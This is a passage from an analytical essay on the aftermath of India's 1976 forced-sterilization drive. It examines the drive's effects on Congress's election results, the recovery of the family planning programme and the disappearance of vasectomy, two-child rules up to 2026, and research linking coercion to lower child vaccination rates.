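Sur concluded that the damage persisted until 2019, but I think the evidence for this is weak. The estimated effect on vote share is negative and significant at the 5 per cent level in six of the twelve elections from 1977 onwards. It is positive and significant in 1984, and not significantly different from zero in 1999, 2009 and 2014. A grievance should fade as the people who hold it die, and it is hard to see why voters would have forgotten the drive in 2014 and remembered it in 2019. Changes in northern politics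 are a likelier explanation for much of the later pattern. Sur's review of earlier research includes other explanations for the decline of Congress, such as the effects of new farming technology and the political rise of lower castes in north India.

Sur attributes the 1984 result to sympathy for Gandhi, whose bodyguards had assassinated her two months before the vote. That explains why Congress did well across India, but the sympathy had to be stronger in the states where her government had increased sterilizations most to produce a positive estimate. People there do not seem to have held a lasting grudge against her.

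He also examined how Congress lost votes. Turnout did not fall in heavily affected states, so former Congress supporters had probably switched parties instead of staying at home. The number of candidates rose by roughly half a candidate per constituency for each unit of excess. Sur took this as a sign that the Emergency had encouraged new opposition parties, but the number of candidates is a poor measure of parties because it includes independents with no organization.

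Finally, he compared the excess ratio with a survey of about 40,000 households in 2011–12. People in high-excess states had slightly less confidence that politicians would keep their promises. Here Sur did cluster his errors by state, and the result was significant only at the looser 10 per cent level. It was also small. At average exposure the difference is about 0.07 on a scale from 1 to 3. With no survey from before the Emergency, nobody can tell whether people in those states had ever trusted politicians more. (Sur's studies of vaccination and public clinics use related measures of exposure and come up later.)

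### The return of Indira Gandhi

Congress soon showed signs of recovery. In 1978, Gandhi founded a new party, Congress (I), and won a by-election in Karnataka. A Congress candidate also won Azamgarh in Uttar Pradesh, a state where the party had lost every seat a year earlier. Meanwhile, the Janata government was breaking up, and the parliament elected in 1977 lasted only 29 months.

In January 1980 Congress (I) won 353 of the 531 seats listed in *Indian election post emergency (2023)*, one more than Congress had won in 1971. Janata and its main splinter party won 72 between them. The party behind the sterilization drive returned to office under the same leader after less than three years out of power.

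Many voters may have been rejecting Janata, whose quarrelling leaders had given them good reason, rather than forgiving Gandhi. The division of the opposition also once again helped Congress turn votes into seats. Sur estimates that Congress lost about 2.5 points of the vote at average exposure in 1980, which may reflect some remaining resentment, although the margin of error is wide. But the same data show no sign that Congress candidates were less likely to win in heavily affected states than they had been in 1971. Resentment damaged Congress, but it did not keep the party out of power after a few years of bad government by Janata.

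Five years later, after Gandhi's death, Congress won more than 400 seats, a total no other party has reached. The sterilization drive is unlikely to be the main cause of the party's weakening in northern India from 1989 onwards, because voters there had by then returned it to power twice.

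## India's family planning programme after 1977

Congress returned to power within three years. Official figures show that sterilization operations slumped for about five years and then rose well above anything India had recorded before the Emergency. Vasectomy never regained its earlier importance, however, and women came to undergo nearly all the surgery. For the programme as a whole, the figures don't support the common claim that family planning never recovered from the sterilization drive, or the milder claim that the drive ruined it for a generation. The headline of Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* poses the stronger claim as a question, asking whether the drive was a blow from which the programme "never recovered".

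### The new government's policy

After Gandhi relaxed the Emergency and called an election, people could protest openly against the sterilization drive, and her Congress government withdrew many of its measures before losing the vote. The Janata government issued its own population policy within months of taking office. (Gulhati dates it to April 1977, though the usual date is June.) The policy ruled out compulsion, renamed the programme "family welfare" and declared full commitment to the old goal of a lower birth rate.

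The government elected in 1977 kept many features of the 1976 policy, according to Gulhati. Both governments wanted to pay people for sterilization, reward states that slowed their population growth, and raise the minimum marriage age for girls to 18. Gulhati found the two policy statements similar enough, except on compulsion, to analyse them together. The major opposition parties, which by then included Congress, had also renounced compulsion. The election therefore discredited forced sterilization among politicians, but not the aim of slowing population growth.

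In March 1978 a member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, asked what sterilization targets the government had set for that year. The junior health minister replied that, because of widespread complaints of coercion, the government had replaced the word "target" with "expected levels of achievement", and "sterilisation" with "voluntary sterilisation". It had also decided not to insist on the expected levels in 1977–78, and had not yet worked out levels for the following year (Rajya Sabha, *Written Answers to Questions*, 1978).

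The decision not to insist probably mattered more than the new vocabulary. A schoolteacher who could have lost her salary for missing a quota in 1976 now had little reason to look for patients. But the government had only suspended its targets, and the minister's answer implied that officials would keep calculating expected levels for later years. Writing in mid-1977, Gulhati thought the drive had left "a tremendous void" and expected new initiatives to take some time.

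### The official figures

The table combines two official series, one on sterilization operations and one on the couple protection rate. The men's share is vasectomies as a percentage of all sterilizations.

| Year | Vasectomies (thousands) | Tubectomies (thousands) | All sterilizations (thousands) | Men's share | Couple protection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1967–68 | 1,648 | 192 | 1,840 | 90% | 6.7% |
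| 1972–73 | 2,613 | 509 | 3,122 | 84% | 14.5% |
| 1973–74 | 403 | 539 | 942 | 43% | 14.7% |
| 1974–75 | 612 | 742 | 1,354 | 45% | 14.8% |
| 1975–76 | 1,438 | 1,231 | 2,669 | 54% | 17.0% |
| 1976–77 | 6,199 | 2,062 | 8,261 | 75% | 23.5% |
| 1977–78 | 188 | 761 | 949 | 20% | 22.5% |
| 1978–79 | 391 | 1,093 | 1,484 | 26% | 22.4% |
| 1979–80 | 473 | 1,305 | 1,778 | 27% | 22.3% |
| 1980–81 | 439 | 1,614 | 2,053 | 21% | 22.8% |
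| 1981–82 | 573 | 2,219 | 2,792 | 21% | 23.7% |
| 1982–83 | 585 | 3,398 | 3,983 | 15% | 25.9% |
| 1986–87 | 809 | 4,234 | 5,043 | 16% | 37.5% |
| 1990–91 | 255 | 3,871 | 4,126 | 6% | 44.1% |
| 1996–97 | 72 | 3,798 | 3,870 | 2% | 45.4% |
| 2007–08 | 227 | 4,792 | 5,019 | 5% | 46.5% |

In the year after the drive, vasectomies fell by 97 per cent and tubectomies by 63 per cent. Use of methods that had played little part in the drive also fell. MOSPI records 44 per cent fewer insertions of intrauterine devices (IUDs, contraceptives that a health worker places in the womb) and about 13 per cent fewer condom users. People may have been avoiding family planning workers altogether. But workers without quotas may also have stopped seeking clients or stopped reporting false cases, and either would have produced the same fall in the figures.

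Tubectomies fell only to their level before the Emergency. There were 761,000 in 1977–78, slightly more than the 742,000 in 1974–75, and by 1981–82 the annual number had passed that of the sterilization drive. Total sterilizations passed their 1974–75 level in 1978–79, and by 1982–83 they had passed the total for every year before the Emergency, including the peak of the vasectomy camps. Vasectomies never again exceeded 809,000 in a year.

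The drive even left the programme ahead on a crude count of operations. The programme recorded 5.6 million more sterilizations during the drive than it would have at the 1975–76 rate, and about 4.4 million fewer over the next four years. This calculation overstates what the drive achieved, because the 1976–77 total includes operations that were never performed and others on couples who would have had no more children anyway. It also leaves out the suffering of people sterilized against their will.

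The couple protection rate moved much more slowly than the number of operations, because it measures how many couples are protected at a given time. A couple who choose sterilization stay in the count until the wife is too old to have children. In MoSPI's *Couples Currently and Effectively Protected*, the number of couples protected by sterilization fell from 22.25 million in 1976–77 to 22.00 million a year later, although doctors had performed 949,000 new operations. About 1.2 million couples must therefore have left the count during the year. Operations exceeded the number of departures again in 1978–79, but the number of couples in India was growing too, so the rate went on slipping until it reached 22.3 per cent in 1979–80. It then nearly doubled, to 44.1 per cent in 1990–91. (The 17 per cent in the table for 1975–76 is lower than the government's earlier figure of 19 per cent because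 this series counts only half of condom users as effectively protected.)

Between 1970–71 and 1974–75 the rate had risen by about 1.1 points a year. At that pace it would have reached 20.3 per cent in 1979–80, so even its lowest point after the drive was 2 points above the earlier trend, a difference of about 2.3 million couples. That difference would disappear if just over a quarter of the drive's operations were fictitious or came too late to prevent any births, which is quite possible given how recruiters had worked.

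The recovery of the 1980s is more certain, because a household survey confirms part of it. *Disappearing male sterilization in India* (Salve and Shekhar, 2023) compiles results from five rounds of the National Family Health Survey. In the first round, in 1992–93, 27.4 per cent of married women had had a tubectomy and 3.5 per cent relied on their husband's vasectomy. The total, 30.9 per cent, is close to the official figure of 30.3 per cent for that year.

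The official figures for other methods look badly inflated. Officials claimed that IUDs protected 6.3 per cent of couples, while the survey found 1.9 per cent of women using one. For pills and condoms, the official figure was 6.9 per cent and the survey figure was 3.6 per cent. The survey found only 36.5 per cent using any modern method, so the official rate of about 44 per cent exaggerates the recovery. Most of the real growth was in sterilization, which the drive had supposedly discredited.

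These figures cannot show what would have happened without the drive. A programme that had kept people's trust might have grown faster in the late 1970s or persuaded more couples to use temporary methods. Still, the total fertility rate, the average number of children a woman can expect to have, fell from 5.2 in 1971 to 1.9 in 2024 (Ramanathan, 2026, *Policies to reverse low fertility in India*). If the drive turned many Indians against small families, the effect did not last long enough to stop that decline.

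### How sterilization became women's business

The shift from sterilizing men to sterilizing women began before the Emergency. Men accounted for 90 per cent of sterilizations in 1967–68, but their share fell every year until the mass sterilization camps briefly raised it. Tubectomies outnumbered vasectomies in 1973–74 and 1974–75, after the camps ended and before the Emergency began. The Emergency sterilization drive interrupted this trend for a year, then probably accelerated it by discrediting efforts to sterilize men.

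Politicians had good reason to avoid sterilizing men after 1977. Officials had rounded up men for sterilization in 1976, and many people believed that Congress had lost the election because of this. Women in poor households had less power to refuse an operation and fewer ways to retaliate politically. After Indira Gandhi returned to office in January 1980, the programme expanded quickly, almost entirely through operations on women. Tubectomies rose from 1.31 million in 1979–80 to 4.26 million in 1985–86, while vasectomies rose by only 167,000. This pattern fits a deliberate decision to avoid men, but the evidence is circumstantial, and ministers would have had little reason to record such a decision.

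New surgical methods made the shift from vasectomy to female sterilization easier. Laparoscopy, which spread through the Indian programme from about 1980, lets a surgeon reach the fallopian tubes through a small cut using a thin telescope. Women could go home the same day, and one surgeon could operate on dozens of them at a camp. Vasectomy remained safer and simpler, but it no longer had a decisive advantage for administrators who wanted to sterilize large numbers of people quickly.

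The restraint of 1977–78 did not last, and those administrators were soon working to targets again. Salve and Shekhar date the later form of the cash payment scheme to 1981. They also write that India discontinued its target-driven programme only after the 1994 population conference in Cairo. Ending the targets a second time made little difference to the number of sterilizations, which fell from 4.58 million in 1994–95 to 3.87 million in 1996–97 but reached 4.74 million by 2000–01. Doctors were performing more sterilizations every year than in any year before 1976, almost all of them on women.

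For many women, sterilization became the only modern contraceptive they ever used. In *Does early childbearing and a sterilization-focused family planning programme in India*, Matthews, Padmadas and colleagues found that couples in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh limited their families almost entirely by sterilization, and at ever younger ages. A tubectomy does not help a woman who has already had her children early and close together to space those births, and short gaps between births endanger infants. The India Forum's *Planning the Family, Planning the Nation* (2021) attributes the pattern to the programme's top-down approach, which made sterilization the default for poor and working-class women.

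India's reliance on female sterilization is extreme by international standards. According to United Nations estimates for 2019 in *Down But Not Out*, the method accounted for 68 per cent of all contraceptive use in India, against 24 per cent worldwide. About 103 million Indian women of reproductive age relied on it, nearly half the world total.

Coercion through penalties and force became much less common after 1977, but the pressure to produce numbers continued. Health workers earned a fee for each woman they brought in, and the woman received a payment too. The News Minute's *World Population Day* describes poor women "herded into sterilisation camps for small monetary rewards". A woman could refuse without losing her job or ration card, which was a real improvement on 1976. But a woman who agreed may not have made an informed choice, especially if nobody had offered her any other method.

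Surgery at the camps could also be fatal. On 8 November 2014, at a government camp near Bilaspur in the central state of Chhattisgarh, one surgeon operated on 83 women in a few hours, although government guidelines allowed no more than 30 operations a day. At least 13 women died after surgery at that camp and others in the district the same week. The state government blamed contaminated medicines, while independent investigators pointed to infection and hurried surgery in a filthy, disused building. In 2016 the Supreme Court ordered governments to end sterilization camps within three years.

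The deaths caused a national scandal, but no government lost power because of them. Before the 1977 election, any man with a few children might have expected to face forced sterilization. By 2014, the people at risk were poor women who had, at least formally, agreed to the operation.

### Why vasectomy disappeared

Memory of the Emergency is the most common explanation for the disappearance of vasectomy. Salve and Shekhar list the method's coercive history first among the reasons men refuse it, followed by stigma, ignorance and myths about its effects. They do not measure how much each contributes.

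The fall in vasectomies in 1977–78 is weaker evidence that the memory of forced sterilization kept men away than it looks, because the number had also fallen sharply before any government rounded people up. In 1973–74, when the camps ended, vasectomies dropped by 85 per cent, from 2.61 million to 403,000. Large numbers of vasectomies had always depended on large campaigns. In 1977–78 the number fell by 6.0 million. A return to the 1973–74 level would have accounted for 5.8 million of that, so on this comparison only the remaining 215,000 or so needs further explanation, such as fear or disgust.

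That remainder was still more than half of what an ordinary year might have brought, but it did not last. By 1978–79 the number of vasectomies was close to its 1973–74 level. From 1980–81 to 1988–89 it averaged 625,000 a year, slightly more than in 1974–75. Because India had more couples by then, the rate per thousand couples was 4.9, lower than the 5.9 of 1974–75 but still above the 4.0 of 1973–74.

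Men's share of sterilizations suggests a much larger loss. If it had stayed at the 45 per cent of 1974–75 while the programme expanded, Indian men would have had about 2.2 million vasectomies in 1985–86 instead of 640,000. Any estimate of the drive's damage to vasectomy therefore depends on what the expanded programme of the 1980s would have offered men without the drive. The share was already falling, so 45 per cent is probably too high a benchmark. But the programme quadrupled tubectomies between 1977–78 and 1982–83 while vasectomies stayed under 600,000, and it seems very unlikely that officials were promoting both equally.

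Vasectomy's final collapse came surprisingly late. The number of operations fell from 809,000 in 1986–87 to 342,000 three years later and 72,000 in 1996–97. Per thousand couples, vasectomies were about fourteen times as common in the tenth year after the drive as in the twentieth. Fear of a campaign should be strongest just after it, so something other than fresh memories must have caused this late decline.

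In surveys, the share of married women relying on a husband's vasectomy fell from about 3.5 per cent in 1992–93 to 0.3 per cent in 2015–16. Much of this decline reflects the ageing of the men sterilized in the 1970s and how few younger men had the operation. The surveys include couples who had the operation years earlier and drop them once the wife reaches 50, so a woman who was 30 when her husband was forcibly sterilized in 1976 had left the count by 1998–99. The figures can therefore give a misleading impression of when men turned away from vasectomy.

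If memory explains the disappearance of vasectomy, the method should also have declined most in the states where the drive grew most abruptly. The table compares each state's excess ratio for 1976–77 (the increase in operations divided by the previous year's total) with the survey figures that Salve and Shekhar collected.

| State | Excess ratio, 1976–77 | Wives relying on vasectomy, 1992–93 | 1998–99 | 2019–21 |
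| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Madhya Pradesh | 7.9 | 5.1% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Uttar Pradesh | 5.5 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Himachal Pradesh | 5.0 | 3.2% | 7.3% | 3.3% |
| Haryana | 2.8 | 5.0% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Tamil Nadu | 1.1 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Maharashtra | 0.4 | 6.2% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Kerala | 0.3 | 6.5% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Vasectomy disappeared as completely in Kerala, where the drive barely changed the pace of sterilization, as in Uttar Pradesh. In Himachal Pradesh, where operations grew sixfold in 1976–77, the share of wives relying on vasectomy more than doubled in the 1990s, which could only have happened if many men were newly choosing it. Across the 17 states in the earlier comparison with election results, the correlation between the excess ratio and vasectomy use in 2019–21 is about +0.3, whereas lasting local resentment would make it negative.

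The evidence covers only seventeen states, several of which have changed their borders, and vasectomy is now so rare nearly everywhere that small differences mean little. A comparison between states would also miss a fear that men shared across the whole country. Still, Himachal Pradesh is strong evidence against the idea that coercion made vasectomy unacceptable for good, because men there had more reason than most to hate the operation, yet within a generation they were using it more than men anywhere else in India.

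Beliefs about masculinity are another possible explanation. Governance Now's *The missing men in India's family planning story* (2026) describes persistent beliefs that vasectomy makes a man less masculine and that contraception is a woman's job. In the 2005–06 survey, a substantial minority of men, 22 per cent, agreed that contraception was women's business and that men should not have to worry about it, but most did not. Such beliefs were probably no weaker in the 1960s, when men had most of the sterilizations. They may therefore explain why few men volunteer, but they do not easily explain the change since then.

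Provider habits fit the timing better. Governance Now points out that health workers mostly discuss contraception with women, during pregnancy, at the birth and just afterwards. Husbands are usually absent when someone raises sterilization with a new mother in the ward. As more women gave birth in clinics and surgeons got used to tubectomy, couples who wanted no more children would find only that operation readily available. The article traces this arrangement to the programme's earliest phases, but that does not match the official figures well. Women outnumbered men among patients in the late 1950s, when doctors performed at most 42,000 sterilizations a year, but from 1960 to 1972–73 most patients were men.

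Few men come forward for vasectomies, though money does not seem to be the obstacle. Salve and Shekhar report that the government spends 1,500 rupees on each vasectomy, of which the man keeps 1,100, and 1,000 rupees on each tubectomy. But 1,100 rupees is only a few days' wages for a labourer, whereas the Ernakulam camp in 1970 offered a package worth about a month's income. The higher payment for men therefore does not show how many would accept a very large one, or whether it would be right to offer it.

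Vasectomy is also rare in countries that never forced it on anyone. According to *Down But Not Out*, men in sub-Saharan Africa hardly use it, and in poor and middle-income countries other than China, an average of about 0.5 per cent of women of reproductive age rely on it. The number of users worldwide fell from 44 million in 2001 to 17 million in 2019. Use roughly halved in Britain and New Zealand, which had no comparable campaign of forced sterilization. The review attributes this to programmes and donors concentrating on women almost everywhere.

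India's present level of vasectomy use is unremarkable, but its history is more unusual because few poor countries had performed so many vasectomies before use declined. Low use is not inevitable in Asia, since nearly 17 per cent of married women in South Korea and 13 per cent in Bhutan relied on vasectomy in surveys from 2009 and 2010.

The drive probably had its most lasting effect on vasectomy through officials and health workers, who now had a strong reason to stop asking men to be sterilized just as laparoscopy made it easier to ask women. Fear among men can explain the depth of the slump in 1977–78, but not the partial recovery of the 1980s, the collapse that followed, or what happened in Himachal Pradesh.

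### India in 2026

The sixth National Family Health Survey, for 2023–24, found that 36.5 per cent of married women aged 15 to 49 had had a tubectomy, while only 0.5 per cent relied on a vasectomy. According to Governance Now, 69.1 per cent of couples used some form of contraception, up from 66.7 per cent in the previous survey, and the fertility rate was 2.0. By that measure, Indians almost everywhere have adopted the small families that the planners of 1976 wanted, though mostly without vasectomies.

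Governments have tried to bring men back into the programme. The National Health Policy of 2017 set a goal of raising men's share of sterilizations from under 5 per cent to at least 30 per cent. According to Salve and Shekhar, doctors performed 55,324 vasectomies and 3.4 million tubectomies in 2019–20, so men's share was 1.6 per cent. Local campaigns have done little better. Health officials in Bihar ran a three-week sterilization drive in July 2026, and Hindustan Times' *98% women, only 2% men opt for sterilisation in 20-day drive* (2026) reports that men made up only 2 per cent of the 15,033 participants, or about 300. In Pune, Pudhari's *Pune Family Planning* reports that 389 men and 8,422 women were sterilized.

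Targets also persist under other names. Drawing on fieldwork in the north-eastern state of Assam, Sarma (2026) reports in *Men, Masculinities, and Reproduction* that vasectomy campaigns single out marginalized men and that health workers still rely on women to meet their targets. The recruiters of 1976 also went after the men with the least power to object, though they could make threats that today's health workers cannot.

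The strongest challenge to these campaigns now comes from people who think India has too few births. In September 2026 the Economic Advisory Council to the Prime Minister published a working paper, *The Ghost of Population Past*. According to Business Standard's *With TFR at 1.9, EAC-PM calls for end to sterilisation incentives* (2026), the paper found that about 80 per cent of the money for family planning incentives and compensation goes to sterilization. In some high-priority states the incentive for a permanent method is up to ten times that for a reversible one. The western state of Gujarat has had below-replacement fertility for a decade, yet it budgeted 120 million rupees in 2026–27 for health workers to recruit 120,000 people for permanent methods.

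The council recommended ending these payments but keeping the operations available. The New Indian Express' *India's fertility rate has fallen below replacement level* (2026) reports that Sanjeev Sanyal, the council member who shared the paper, said it does not oppose family planning for health, birth spacing or personal choice. He said the paper's central argument is that the state should stop treating population control as a goal. Annual births in India have fallen from a peak of about 29 million in 2001 to under 23 million.

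The backlash of 1977 also did not stop politicians from penalizing large families. The later rules penalized having a third child but did not require anyone to be sterilized. A 1994 law in Haryana, the state where police had surrounded Uttawar in 1976, barred people with more than two living children from village councils. The Supreme Court upheld it in 2003. In January 2001 the Congress government of Madhya Pradesh, where sterilizations had grown more abruptly in 1976–77 than in any other large state, barred people with more than two children from government jobs and made having a further child a disciplinary offence.

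These rules are now losing support. On 4 November 2026 two Supreme Court judges heard the case of Mangala Ingle, a village council head in Maharashtra whom officials had disqualified for having a third child. Yadav's *Laws penalising having more than 2 children have become irrelevant* reports that the judges wrote that fear of overpopulation had "crumbled" as fertility fell from 3 to 1.9, and that such laws force people to choose between having children and taking part in democracy. They stayed the proceedings against Ingle and asked a larger bench to reconsider the 2003 judgment. Free Press Journal's *Two-Child Norm May No Longer Be Relevant* reports that they set her disqualification aside, but the passage Yadav quotes from the ruling refers to a stay. Hindustan Times' *Policies need to be in tune with reality* (2026) reports that the judges also warned that these laws could harm women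 most.

Two weeks later Madhya Pradesh scrapped its two-child rule for government jobs. Prokerala's *MP scraps two-child bar for govt jobs; employees to face no action* (2026) reports that the change will help more than 30,000 teachers in one department alone. The chief minister asked why only government employees should be limited to two children. Hindustan Times' *India’s changing population trends demand a new demographic policy* (2026) reports that only a few states still have two-child rules.

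Kang, in *Scrapping The Two-Child Norm Will Be Counterproductive For India*, argues that dropping the two-child norm where fertility is still high would widen the imbalance between regions. However, Bhattacharjee (2026), in *From population explosion to population decline*, lists only four states where fertility is still above the replacement level of 2.1: Bihar, Meghalaya, Uttar Pradesh and Jharkhand.

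The sterilization drive plays little part in the official case against the two-child rules. The judges cited reproductive autonomy, but they and the prime minister's advisers argued mainly from the birth rate. Had fertility stayed at 3 children per woman, the penalties might well have survived, as they did in court in 2003. Andhra Pradesh's government has already moved to encouraging births. In May 2026 its chief minister announced a payment of 30,000 rupees to couples who have a third child. The state's primary health centres had monthly sterilization quotas in 1976, and *Why Are Indian Women Still Bearing The Contraception Burden?* (Sruti, 2026) reports that the state now has the highest rate of female sterilization in India.

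## Distrust of vaccines and public clinics in India

Sterilization recovered within about five years, but the health workers who recruited for the drive also vaccinated children and delivered babies, so families that had learned to avoid them could miss those services too. Economists have found signs of this. Children born just after the drive were less likely to be vaccinated in the states that had used the most coercion, and vaccination was still lower in those states four decades later. The evidence that the drive caused the early gap is fairly good, but it is much weaker for the later gap because the states near Delhi differed from the rest of India in many other ways.

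### One ministry and one set of nurses

The Ministry of Health and Family Planning ran the sterilization drive, and in 1978, under a new name, it launched India's first national immunization programme. Sur (2021), in *Why is the Vaccination Rate Low in India?*, argues that this overlap spread distrust from sterilization to immunization. The nurse-midwives and community health workers who had pressed villagers to be sterilized soon asked to inject the same villagers' children. These workers had also been under pressure. In Uttar Pradesh, more than 24,000 health department employees lost their pay for June 1976 because of missed sterilization quotas.

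Vaccination depends on trust more than most medical care does, because parents cannot tell a vaccine from any other liquid in a syringe and cannot see it working. Giving birth in a government hospital also required trust, particularly after 1977, when the family planning programme turned to sterilizing women and often approached them around the time they gave birth.

Vaccination rates could also have fallen for reasons unrelated to trust. Staff trying to meet sterilization quotas had less time for other work, and some may later have been afraid to visit villages where they or their colleagues had used force. Researchers therefore need to show both that fewer children received services and that parents were refusing them.

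Distrust has spread in this way in other countries. In Pakistan, the CIA used a vaccination campaign as cover while trying to confirm where Osama bin Laden was living. The Taliban publicized the ruse, and economists later found that fewer parents had their children vaccinated. Researchers have also reported that people used health services less after Peru's sterilization campaign of the 1990s.

### Brothers and sisters born either side of 1976

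*When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations*, by the economists Charlotte Pelras and Andréa Renk (2022), provides the best evidence on the years just after the drive. They measured coercion in each state by taking the number of sterilizations in 1976–77 above the central government's target and dividing it by that target. A state that exactly met its target scores 0, and a state that performed twice its target scores 1, meaning that half of its operations were "excessive".

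Sur instead uses the excess ratio, which compares 1976–77 with the previous year. The two measures can give very different pictures of the same state, as the commission's totals show. (Pelras and Renk took their figures from the health ministry's yearbooks, which differ slightly.)

| State | Excess over the central target | Excess over the previous year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Haryana | 3.3 | 2.8 |
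| Madhya Pradesh | 2.7 | 7.9 |
| West Bengal | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| Andhra Pradesh | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Maharashtra | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Tamil Nadu | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Kerala | −0.1 | 0.3 |

Uttar Pradesh, the most populous state, is close to the average on Pelras and Renk's measure but near the top on Sur's, because it had performed so few operations in 1975–76. Pelras and Renk preferred to measure against the target because a single unusual year affects it less. Their choice makes the generous assumption that the central government's target was a reasonable guide to how many people each state could sterilize without force.

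They checked their measure against the Shah Commission's records. The eight states with the most coercion had 3.1 complaints about family planning per 100,000 people, compared with 0.7 in the eight with the least, and six times as many reports per head of unmarried people being sterilized. Reported deaths hardly differed, at 0.36 and 0.31 per 100,000. That is what one would expect if deaths depended on the quality of the surgery more than on how officials had found the patients. (Pelras and Renk count 9,566 complaints of compulsion in the commission's report, far more than the 600 or so given earlier. The two figures probably cover different sets of complaints.)

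Pelras and Renk took their data on children from a 1982 survey of rural households, in which interviewers asked women aged 15 to 50 about each child's vaccinations. The researchers looked at whether each child had received any vaccine, and specifically the "triple antigen" vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. They also knew whether each woman's last two births had taken place in a hospital.

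Pelras and Renk then used difference-in-differences in two ways. The first compares siblings. If a mother in Haryana had her older child vaccinated but not the one born in 1978, and a mother in Kerala had both vaccinated, the difference between the two families counts as evidence of an effect. Because this method compares each mother only with herself, it does not matter that mothers in Haryana were poorer or less educated to begin with. But it can use only the roughly 1,500 women who had children both before and after April 1976. The second compares older and younger children in the same village, so it can include far more families.

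The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, when coercion rises by one unit. The p-value, in brackets, is the probability of finding an effect at least this large if coercion made no difference.

| Outcome | Average for all children | Comparing siblings | Comparing children in one village |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any vaccine | 75% | −13.8 (0.014) | −13.6 (0.010) |
| Triple antigen vaccine | 20–22% | −7.3 (0.225) | −7.0 (0.061) |
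| Born in a hospital | 8% | −10.4 (0.163) | −6.0 (0.057) |

These p-values are more trustworthy than those in Sur's election study because Pelras and Renk clustered their standard errors by state and corrected for having only 16 states. The two methods also give nearly identical estimates for vaccines. The hospital result is harder to believe, since the estimated fall of 10 percentage points is larger than the share of children born in hospital. When they split the children into two-year age groups, hospital births rose slightly just after the Emergency.

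The best-known estimate from this research is that coercion lowered a child's chance of getting any vaccine by 17 per cent. In *Sterilizations and immunization in India*, an earlier version of the study, Pelras and Renk (2021) gave this as the effect of one standard deviation of coercion, a typical difference between states. In the 2022 version, it is the effect of a full unit of coercion, and one standard deviation (0.74 units) lowers the chance by 14 per cent. For the triple antigen vaccine, a full unit lowers the chance by 34 per cent and a standard deviation by 27 per cent. Pelras and Renk also calculate that 6 million fewer children got that vaccine, out of 37 million aged up to six, but their estimated fall of 7.3 percentage points amounts to 2.7 million children.

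### How far to trust the early result

Comparing siblings does not remove one weakness in the figure for "any vaccine". Before the Emergency, 84 per cent of the children in the sample had received some vaccine, but only 18 per cent had received the triple antigen. Polio vaccine did not reach Indian towns until 1979–80, so most of the other vaccinated children must have been vaccinated against smallpox or tuberculosis. Smallpox vaccination stopped after the disease disappeared. If the high-coercion states had relied more on smallpox vaccination, ending it would have lowered their figures more, even if parents trusted the nurses as much as ever. Pelras and Renk acknowledge that changes in the available vaccines may affect this outcome.

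The triple antigen vaccine is a better test because doctors gave it to young children throughout the period. The estimates for it are less certain, and the one based on siblings could easily be due to chance. But when Pelras and Renk compared states above and below the median for coercion, the vaccination rate among younger children in the same village fell by almost 16 percentage points more in the high-coercion states, with a p-value of 0.007. Because a toddler without the vaccine in 1982 might still have received it later, they also restricted the sample to children who had been at least four years old either at the time of the Emergency or at the time of the survey. The estimate held up, though the smaller sample increased the margin of error.

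Pelras and Renk also looked for other explanations. The number of clinics and health staff did not grow more slowly overall in high-coercion states, although new primary health centres came later there. Mothers did not change how long they breastfed, so parents had probably not started to care less about their children's health. These checks make a shortage of services or a general neglect of children less likely explanations, but they cannot rule out that vaccinators stayed away from hostile villages, because a nurse who never left the health centre would still appear in the staffing figures.

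If fear of health workers was the cause, families near a hospital should have reacted most, since they were easier to recruit and more likely to see patients return with infections. Vaccination rates near rural hospitals roughly fit this explanation. A unit of coercion reduced the chance of receiving any vaccine by 28 percentage points for children within five kilometres of a rural hospital, compared with 12 points for children further away. For the triple antigen vaccine, the reductions were 15 and 4 points. However, only about 1,300 children lived that close. Distance to the smaller primary health centres made no consistent difference, and hospital births fell more among families who lived far from a hospital.

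The results for different social groups fit the theory less well. Officials had mainly targeted poor people and minorities for sterilization, but the estimated fall in children receiving any vaccination was larger among households above the poverty line, and larger among caste Hindus than among the religious minorities, lower castes and tribal groups that Pelras and Renk counted together as minorities. It was also larger among the children of literate mothers. Pelras and Renk suggest that educated people knew more about what had happened in their state. That is plausible, and news must have mattered, since more than 98 per cent of Indians had not been sterilized. But the pattern could also reflect the spread of the triple antigen vaccine, which in these years was mainly reaching educated families. If it spread faster in the low-coercion states for any reason, the gap between states would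 be largest among those families.

Pelras and Renk had no survey question about trust, so they inferred distrust from behaviour. Their revised paper, *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (*World Development*, 2023), measures coercion by the increase in sterilizations in each district, which is closer to what a family would have seen, and reaches the same conclusion. The 2022 version had district records for only about half of the sample, and the effects were smaller but still negative.

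Vaccination probably fell behind for several years after 1976 in the places where coercion was heaviest. The size of the gap is uncertain, and 17 per cent is probably not the best estimate.

### Vaccination four decades later

Sur looked for lasting damage in a 2015–16 national health survey that recorded 13 vaccine doses for children under five. He compared states directly, adjusting for the family's wealth, religion, caste and education and for the current number of doctors and hospitals. He found that completion of all 13 doses was about 3 percentage points lower at the average level of excess sterilization than it would have been with no excess.

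That comparison could mislead if officials had used more force where people already avoided clinics. To address this, Sur used an instrumental variable, something that affected the drive's intensity but has no other connection with vaccination today. He chose the distance from Delhi to each state's capital, because Sanjay Gandhi's power over chief ministers weakened with distance. Earlier research had found that this distance explained two thirds of the variation between states in excess sterilization.

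Suppose that states 1,000 kilometres closer to Delhi had two more units of excess sterilization in 1976–77, and that the share of their children who are fully vaccinated today is 4 percentage points lower. The method attributes the whole gap to the excess sterilization, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 2 points per unit. If states nearer Delhi have lower vaccination rates for any other reason, the method wrongly attributes that part of the gap to the sterilization drive.

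By this method, the drive reduced full vaccination by 8.1 percentage points at average exposure, in a sample where 32.1 per cent of children were fully vaccinated. The effect was largest for the polio and hepatitis B doses due at birth. Home births were also more common in the affected states, and women were less likely to have check-ups during pregnancy. Many children may therefore have missed those doses because no nurse was present when they were born, rather than because their parents refused them.

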